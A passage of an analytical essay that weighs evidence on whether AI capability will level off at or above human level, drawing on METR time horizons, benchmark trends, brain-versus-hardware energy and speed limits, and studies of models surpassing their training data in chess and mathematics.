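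The think tank goes too far in saying that the new models effectively debunked the paper, because the two-part model predicted no plateau before the summer. The paper also calls continued exponential growth plausible and says its aim is to show how fragile such forecasts are. It succeeds, though its own forecast also proved fragile. METR's newer results, from November 2026, show no general plateau so far.

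### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander recommends that people who don't claim to understand what drives AI progress use Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives it another seven years on average, with a 22% chance that the trend ends in less than two.

The figure comes from a Pareto distribution. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is (T/(T + s))^a, where a is a constant. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance of ending within two more is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, if a = 1, and 40% if a = 2. The median remaining time equals T when a = 1, and the mean remaining time equals T when a = 2. Alexander mentions both the average and the median, and says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

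The starting date matters even more. If the trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, the chance that it ends within two years of the essay is about 55%, even with a = 1. If it began in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, the chance is 3%.

Critics of the essay object that the rule works only for some kinds of process. It suits a book that has been in print for a century, which may well last another, but not a person who has lived that long. To apply the rule to AI, we would have to know that its progress resembles the book's survival, which is close to the original question. Alexander's defenders reply that he offers the rule only as a default, and that anyone who expects a plateau sooner should say what information they are using. That is reasonable, but anyone who is confident that machines will overtake humans should do the same. Seven more years of progress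 are enough only if machines are close enough to human level to reach it in that time. Alexander also counts any change in a trend's shape as its "end", so the end could be an acceleration.

The blog post *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* argues for models with enough structure to be proved wrong. Von Foerster's formula was admirable by that standard because it predicted a specific date. Lindy's Law is hard to refute with a single trend, no matter when that trend ends.

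From August to October 2026, METR tried the more demanding method of examining the process from inside, by studying Anthropic's unpublished data on training, compute and new models and interviewing its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, by the company's own index, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

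METR saw no major obstacle to progress in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even with its access, METR couldn't confidently predict whether progress would plateau within a year, so a curve fitted to fifteen public results can hardly predict this over several years.

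### How far the time horizons can be trusted

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
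| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the last two models, the 50% horizon doubled and the 80% horizon rose by 6%. Someone watching only the 80% horizon could have concluded that progress had plateaued, but it then rose to four hours with Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

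The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of eleven, far more than the 8% difference between the two logistic curves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains why the interval is so wide. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which it fails. Its suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guessed than measured. The best models now solve most of the tasks, so a few results can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, and it gave Mythos Preview only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours".

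Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed.

A deeper problem is that human working time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both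 are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the present 30 hours or so should follow the same line. If difficulty doesn't increase with length beyond that point, horizons will leap. If it increases steeply, horizons will seem to stall even while models keep improving at the old pace, so a plateau could come from the tasks rather than the machines.

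METR released new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

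Time horizons are also limited as evidence about overtaking because they don't compare the model's success rate with a human one. METR uses human times just to rank the tasks, and it averages only the times of people who succeeded. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't show whether the model does such tasks more reliably than an engineer would.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids running out of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that the model's score is close to 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). It then fits these values to all the known scores. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, an easy old benchmark and a hard new one end up on one scale, and the new one can still measure progress after models reach the top of the old one.

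The index has no maximum, and its best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Neither figure suggests a slowdown, but a steady rise over two years is consistent with the early or middle part of many different S-curves.

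The points have no meaning outside the index, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

Both measures also depend heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused their training on these areas, partly because automatic checking makes it easy to reward correct answers. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of task.

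Figures from real work support the warning. Naam estimates that AI agents at OpenAI complete 80% of research tasks that would take a person 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments. For Google, the figure is nine minutes. Extrapolating from Epoch's index and METR's horizons gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

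The gap between benchmarks and real work is good evidence that machines are further from human level at this work than benchmarks suggest, but much weaker evidence about where they will plateau. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Staff may also have changed which jobs they gave the agents as the agents improved.

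### Two tests with a human line

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI system scored about 3% when the test appeared in March 2025 and 95% about sixteen months later. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they will flatten near the top whether or not the underlying ability is still improving. But the 95% score does show that any ceiling for machines on puzzles of this kind is above the level of the average test-taker.

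Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the best AI score was 0.5% at the release in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

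Both results came out on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. A forecaster would see much room left for improvement if the series ended with the first result, but little if it ended with the second. Neither curve would have been easy to predict in March, when every system still scored at the bottom.

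## How far physics, speed and numbers could take machines beyond the brain

Past progress doesn't show where machine capability will level off. We can also look for a ceiling by estimating how much better than the brain physics would allow a thinking system to be. Machines have little room to pass us if the brain is near that limit, but if it is far below, something other than physics would have to keep them from passing us.

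### Whether evolution has reached a limit

Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached, or nearly reached, an upper bound on intelligence. Evolution has been changing brains for hundreds of millions of years, so it would be a coincidence if it had produced the best possible one shortly before people began to build computers.

Nothing suggests that only the best possible brain could invent computers, so the coincidence remains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation than near the maximum that biology allows, because a species can start one as soon as it is clever enough.

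Evolution also worked under constraints that don't apply to engineers. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, lists the slow firing of neurons, the energy a body can spare and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Such constraints could have stopped the brain from growing even if a larger one would have been more intelligent.

Humans might still be at a local maximum, where every small change makes a brain worse. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably still be an improvement. Engineers can also go straight to a very different design without building the worse ones in between.

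Walsh agrees that we have no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but he sees equally little reason to think that any limit must be far above us. Physical limits such as the speed of light constrain every machine, and others may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships for humans, inferred from the correlation between brain size and social group size among primates.

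This rejoinder is a problem for an intelligence explosion, which requires that intelligence far above ours be possible. Machines could still overtake us if the limit were only slightly above our level. Walsh also says that the physical limits on an electronic machine are likely to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits on the brain, so it is hard to see why the machine would reach its limit first. Dunbar's number does not support his argument much either, because if group size rises with brain size, a larger brain could presumably keep track of more relationships.

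Walsh's other limits come from mathematics. No computer can solve an undecidable problem, however fast it is, and for some solvable problems the work grows faster than any exponential improvement in hardware. These limits also apply to people, so they can't keep machines less capable than us. At most, they prevent machines from surpassing people at tasks that people already do as well as possible.

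### Hutter's bounded measure of intelligence

Whether intelligence has an upper limit depends on how we define intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources. A speed explosion need not cause an intelligence explosion.

For intelligence itself he uses a definition from earlier work, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything an agent can act in, such as a game, a market or a laboratory. The agent's score is

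Υ = Σ 2^(−K) V

where the sum runs over all computable environments. V is the agent's expected performance in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and one that takes an extra bit to describe counts half as much.

The score always lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI would need infinite computation, so no real machine can equal it, but machines could get ever closer. Hutter compares this with chess. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would be a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could do it, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

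On this measure, intelligence has a ceiling, which at face value makes an explosion impossible. Hutter notes that rescaling a program's intelligence I to 1/(1 − I) would remove the ceiling, but he finds the original scale more plausible because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.500.

Machines can overtake humans on either scale if humans score below the best that a real machine can achieve. Hutter considers whether we are already close to the top. People have often called behaviour irrational and then found it sensible once they understood its goals, so perhaps we are "near-optimal goal achievers". He doubts this but says he can't rule it out. In that case even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than us, though they would still have overtaken us. He suggests that a tiny lead might also matter a great deal in practice, as it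 does in a race decided by a split second.

He himself expects that machines could do better than people in a wider range of environments. He extrapolates from the fact that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series ends near us. This doesn't prove his view, but the opposite view has less support.

### Comparing the hardware

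Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in floating-point operations (additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions) per second.

Carlsmith mainly estimated the computation needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, between 10^13 and 10^15 times a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, but gave those estimates less weight.

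Joseph Carlsmith concluded that a computer performing 10^15 operations per second could, more likely than not, match the brain at its tasks, and he put the chance that it would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. These figures are very uncertain, and neuroscientists have not reached a consensus. They are also estimates of what would be enough, so a design unlike the brain's might need less.

Even in 2020 a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 operations per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10^17, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. But nobody had the software to make Fugaku think like a person. Carlsmith adds that a computer would need enough memory and fast enough access to it, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it.

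The post *Brain Efficiency*, by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, supplies figures for speed and power. The table sets them beside Carlsmith's.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | about 300 watts for one graphics processor |
| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | about 150,000 kilometres a second |
| Fastest switching | about 1,000 times a second | about a billion times a second |
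| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 would plausibly match it | 10^14 (graphics processor), 4 × 10^17 (Fugaku) |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | can fill a building |

The brain's only advantage over machines is that it uses less power. Its fastest signals take a thousandth of a second to travel ten centimetres. A signal at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could pass messages from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

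However, size and speed don't guarantee intelligence. Cannell notes that elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and that long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning. Yet neither species does mathematics. Engineers have room to build machines larger and faster than the brain, but they still have to find a design that turns that size and speed into intelligence.

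### How close the brain is to the energy limit

Physics puts a minimum price on one step in computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

At that minimum energy per erasure, the brain's 20 watts could power about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain, that is nearly seven million erasures per operation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers to get a 32-bit result has to erase only about 32 bits. By this crude comparison, the brain uses roughly 200,000 times the minimum energy. Across Carlsmith's range, the factor would run from about 2,000 to 20 million.

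The comparison is crude, partly because the brain doesn't multiply 32-bit numbers, but physicists have reached a similar view in other ways. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. For instance, the nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), from the same series, Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its output.

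Cannell argues that the bare formula is the wrong standard because it applies to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. A reliable switch needs up to about one electronvolt per bit, some fifty times the formula's figure. He then estimates how much energy a device built from the best conventional switches and wires would need to do the brain's work.

He starts with the wiring, assuming that a signal uses at least one such unit of energy for every nanometre it travels. For the whole length of the brain's wiring, at about ten bits a second, that adds up to about one watt, or a tenth of a watt if the brain tolerates more errors. He then considers the synapses, each of which in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. To do this with the precision of an 8-bit number, an analogue device needs about 100,000 charge carriers at a tenth of an electronvolt each, so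 all the synapses together would need between a tenth of a watt and one watt. The brain runs on about ten watts by his count, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, another post on the forum, disputes this analysis with good reason. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for moving it, so the energy that wiring uses depends on the kind of wire. Cannell accepts that optical signals use far less energy over long distances, but considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip.

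Cannell's figure for synapses also depends on analogue multiplication. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes at least 5 × 10^−20 joules, about a thirty-thousandth of the energy he allows for each multiplication. No known circuit comes near that minimum. Cannell replies that a digital multiplier needs many switches with wires between them, but that describes known circuits and doesn't establish a physical limit.

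Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's limit, because the limit applies to each erasure and they would make fewer. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), also published by Open Philanthropy, Frank estimates that such "reversible" computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. He warns that reversible computing often brings overheads, which at some point outweigh the energy saved.

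Cannell confines his claim to ordinary, irreversible computers. Even for those, he estimates that the brain is a few factors of ten from the limit if its size can change, since a smaller brain would need shorter wires. His analysis is a serious argument that hardware won't improve a millionfold soon after machines match the brain, which bears on how fast an intelligence explosion could go. It is a much weaker argument against machines overtaking human intelligence, because a machine no more efficient than the brain could still be larger.

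A data centre that draws 946 megawatts uses as much power as about 47 million brains. Present hardware could run far fewer minds on that power. Cannell considers a 300-watt graphics processor roughly equal to a brain in raw computation, and the data centre could power about three million of these. He also calculates that fetching the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from a processor's memory a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. If every mind had to do this separately, the data centre could run about 3,000. That is still as many as the staff of a large research institute, and they wouldn't need to sleep.

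### If machines could think no better than people

Even if the quality of machine thought stopped at the human level, machines might surpass us in other ways. Of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom distinguishes, this limit would rule out only quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. It would still allow a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, and a collective superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group.

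The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as a person could take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. These figures are about right, since two weeks at that speed amount to 38 years. His estimate that it could read an average book in one second is too generous, because that is equivalent to only 17 minutes of human reading. Hall expected Moore's law to supply the extra speed within ten years of the first human-level AI, but at one doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty.

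Extra speed can amount to extra skill, as in chess, where a program that thinks faster can look further ahead in the time allowed. At the rate Thompson and colleagues measured, a program equal to Kasparov would gain about 726 rating points from a thousandfold increase in computing power, giving it an expected score of more than 98% against him.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh objects that speed alone does not bring intelligence. He says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, an example he adapts from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Hall similarly thinks chimpanzees would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked on it.

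Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment. He notes that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He admits this is speculation, and it seems more likely that a dog's brain lacks something that no amount of time would supply. Yampolskiy also notes that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher, which is right as far as test scores go.

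Walsh's fast-thinking dog would still be a dog because speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks. But a machine that already thinks as well as a person lacks no human ability, so the example doesn't apply to it. The example does apply to a machine that matches us at most things and falls short at one, since running it a million times faster would leave the same gap.

Walsh also makes a better point: human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not shorten. Hutter's analysis helps explain why. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes for the agent. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its thought. Its decisions should improve at first, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information.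 A fast machine could read a library in an afternoon, but to learn from a harvest it would still have to wait for the crops to grow.

Such waiting limits the gain from speed, like the bottleneck in Thorstad's example of an algorithm. If a fraction f of a job can't be sped up and the rest runs s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/s). If a ten-month project includes one month of waiting for cells to grow, doing the other nine months' work ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Doing that work a thousand times as fast makes the project 9.9 times as fast, and no speed-up of that work can make the project more than ten times as fast. That limit is far below a thousandfold gain, but finishing in about a tenth of the time is still a large lead over any human team.

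It does more to weaken the idea of a speed explosion, which Chalmers describes. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. But if a tenth of the original two-year cycle, about ten weeks, is factory work that can't be accelerated and must be repeated for each doubling, no later cycle can take less than ten weeks. Speed then grows exponentially at most and never becomes infinite.

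### Many copies

Software is easy to copy, which gives machines an advantage over people. Cannell observes that a brain-sized network would need the memory of about a thousand 2021 graphics processors. Together, these processors would have enough computing power to run a thousand copies of the network at brain speed, though they would use a lot of energy. The hardware needed for the first machine may therefore be enough to run many copies of it.

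Hall thinks many minds together can overcome some limits of a single mind. One scientist forgets, ages, dies and may defend a mistaken theory for a whole career, but the scientific community has gone on learning for centuries. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community.

Hutter is more cautious and sees no clear sign that decisions improve with the number of people who take part in them, although a larger society can produce more inventions in a given time and ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants. Hall says a scientific community succeeds because its members have different biases and one of them eventually hits on the right approach. A thousand copies of one mind would start with the same bias, so his reasoning suggests that developers would have to make the copies differ, or build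 several kinds of machine, to get the benefit of a community.

The simplest way to use copies is to have them all try a task and keep the best result. If the quality of independent attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. On an IQ scale, these are scores of about 138, 149 and 158. The gains have no ceiling in theory, but going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds less than the first few attempts did. A machine of average ability whose attempts varied as much as people do would need billions of attempts to match the highest-ranking person alive.

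A machine that already equalled the best person would need far fewer attempts. The better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so a second attempt would put the machine ahead of a person who had only one.

But attempts by the same system are rarely independent. If three quarters of the variance is common to all of them, the gain from choosing the best is only half as large, and 10,000 attempts add about 1.9 standard deviations. People's results can also overlap heavily, as they did in Epoch AI's 2025 mathematics competition. The average team solved 19% of the questions. If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance at each question, together they would have solved about 81% of them. They actually solved 35%, because nearly all the teams failed on the same questions.

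Someone also has to recognise the best attempt. That is easy where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is harder for philosophical arguments, and METR found in 2026 that models are worse than people at grading them. Forecasters can avoid choosing by taking the median of many predictions, but this removes only the errors that the predictions don't share.

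The productivity surveys by Anthropic and METR are consistent with these limits. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. By the formula for partly accelerated jobs, the part of their work that AI has not sped up therefore takes at most a quarter of the original working time. For the twofold gain at the top of METR's range, that part could take up to half. If the true shares are near these maximums, running more agents would add almost nothing until machines could also take over some of the remaining work.

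## Whether progress stops at the human level

Physics allows machines far larger and faster than a brain. If machine capability still levelled off at the human level, something would have to tie it to human ability. Training might do so, because today's systems learn largely from what people have written and perhaps can't do better than the people who wrote it. Another possible reason is that people may already do some tasks about as well as anything could.

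### Why a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher

A language model first learns to predict what a person would write next. If it learns to predict the moves of mediocre chess players, we would expect it to play mediocre chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a theorem to this effect but also show a way around it.

Suppose that k experts supply the training examples and that each example comes from one of them at random. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that predicts these examples as well as possible learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

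f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + ... + fₖ(y|x))/k

If each answer gets a score, such as 1 for a good chess move and 0 for a bad one, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best expert does at least as well as the model. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner.

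This is a strong argument, but it depends on two assumptions that real systems can violate. The first is that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, whereas people tend to write about subjects they know. The second is that the model gives each answer, including the wrong ones, exactly as often as its teachers do.

### Averaging out mistakes

Developers can change how a model chooses among the answers it has learned by adjusting a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer. Suppose the players a model learned from find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time, but near 0 it finds it almost every time, because the best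 move was the players' most common choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

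At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders that most players of the same level would have avoided.

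The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Better players share more of their mistakes, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, the players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, but three models are a small sample for testing it.

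Averaging can therefore make a machine better than any of its teachers, but no better than their consensus. This helps less against an organised group than against individuals, because a group can also combine its members' judgements, as the superforecasters do when they submit their median. Zhang and colleagues also say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

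### Combining what different people know

A model also learns from people who know different things. If two experts are always right in their own fields and guess among ten answers in the other's, each scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. A model that averages their answer probabilities gives the right answer to every question a probability of 55% and each wrong answer 5%. At a temperature of 1 it also scores 55%, but at a temperature near 0 it picks the most probable answer and scores 100%.

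The same holds if only one of a hundred experts knows the answer. The right answer then has a probability of 10.9% and each wrong one 9.9%, so the right answer is still the most likely. But this works only if the other ninety-nine guess at random, because if they share a misconception, they outvote the one who knows.

No mathematician specializes in every field, so a system that only combined the knowledge of the eight teams in Epoch AI's 2025 competition would have nearly doubled the average team's score. Combining knowledge can also produce new results. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open mathematical problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small, previously overlooked change to a known method.

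### Learning from results

The theorem about imitation doesn't apply to a system that learns by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, began with random moves and saw no human games. It played against itself and learned to prefer moves that led to wins. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

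Developers now train language models first on human text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. The human text still matters because a model learns nothing from rewards it never gets. A few thousand attempts give it something to learn from if one in a thousand succeeds, but almost certainly nothing if one in a trillion does. Imitating human text makes success common enough for reinforcement learning to start, after which human performance no longer sets the limit.

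This method needs a quick and reliable way to check results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast games with driving. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed only hours of self-play to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better cars collecting better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle wherever mistakes have serious consequences or learning requires experiments on people. In such fields, machines may depend on human examples for much longer.

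### Sixty-eight problems nobody had solved

In mathematics the check can be automatic, because a computer can verify any proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Researchers can therefore test AI systems on unsolved problems, where the systems can't succeed by repeating a solution from their training data.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents such a test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's catalogue of them listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no human help or internet access.

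OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

These two solutions show that a system trained on human work can go beyond it, at least in the sense of proving something nobody had proved. They don't establish how original the system was. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. But much of what human mathematicians produce is also new arrangements of old ideas.

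The 3% score is weak evidence of whether machines are better or worse than mathematicians. Bloom chose from problems that nobody had solved, so people had scored zero on them. Comparing machines with people on these problems is also unfair to people, since it leaves out everything they had solved before. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, has the opposite bias. Its problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the proofs, so the human score was bound to be perfect. In its second round, four AI systems between them received at least one passing grade on seven of ten problems.

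The 3% is not a ceiling either, because Epoch AI's further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model, raised the total to five problems. The model solved one of the five in all six attempts, once for only $47, but two others in just one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, for two and a half times as many solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

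The official score may also understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model had to write every step in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

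### How much room is left above people

Even a machine that learns without human examples can't outperform people at a task they already do perfectly. At other tasks, its lead over people can be no larger than the room above human skill, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

Noughts and crosses leaves no room to play better than humans do, because any attentive adult can force a draw. Draughts leaves very little. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the best human players had very rarely lost. Chess leaves a great deal of room, which we know only because programs kept improving long after they had surpassed grandmasters.

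Chance also limits performance. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, an event has probability p. If she forecasts q, the expected value of her Brier score, in which lower is better, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the error that remains even if the forecast is perfect. The second is the error a better forecast could remove. If the true probability is 70% and she says 60%, her expected score is 0.21 + 0.01. Almost all of her error comes from chance, so even the best possible forecaster would score only slightly better.

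But p depends on what a forecaster could know, so more information also lowers the first term. Suppose an unread document would divide these 70% events equally into some with a 90% probability and others with a 50% probability. For someone who reads it, the unavoidable error is 0.09 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17 instead of 0.21. People who seem close to the limit may be close only to the limit for the information they have had time to gather.

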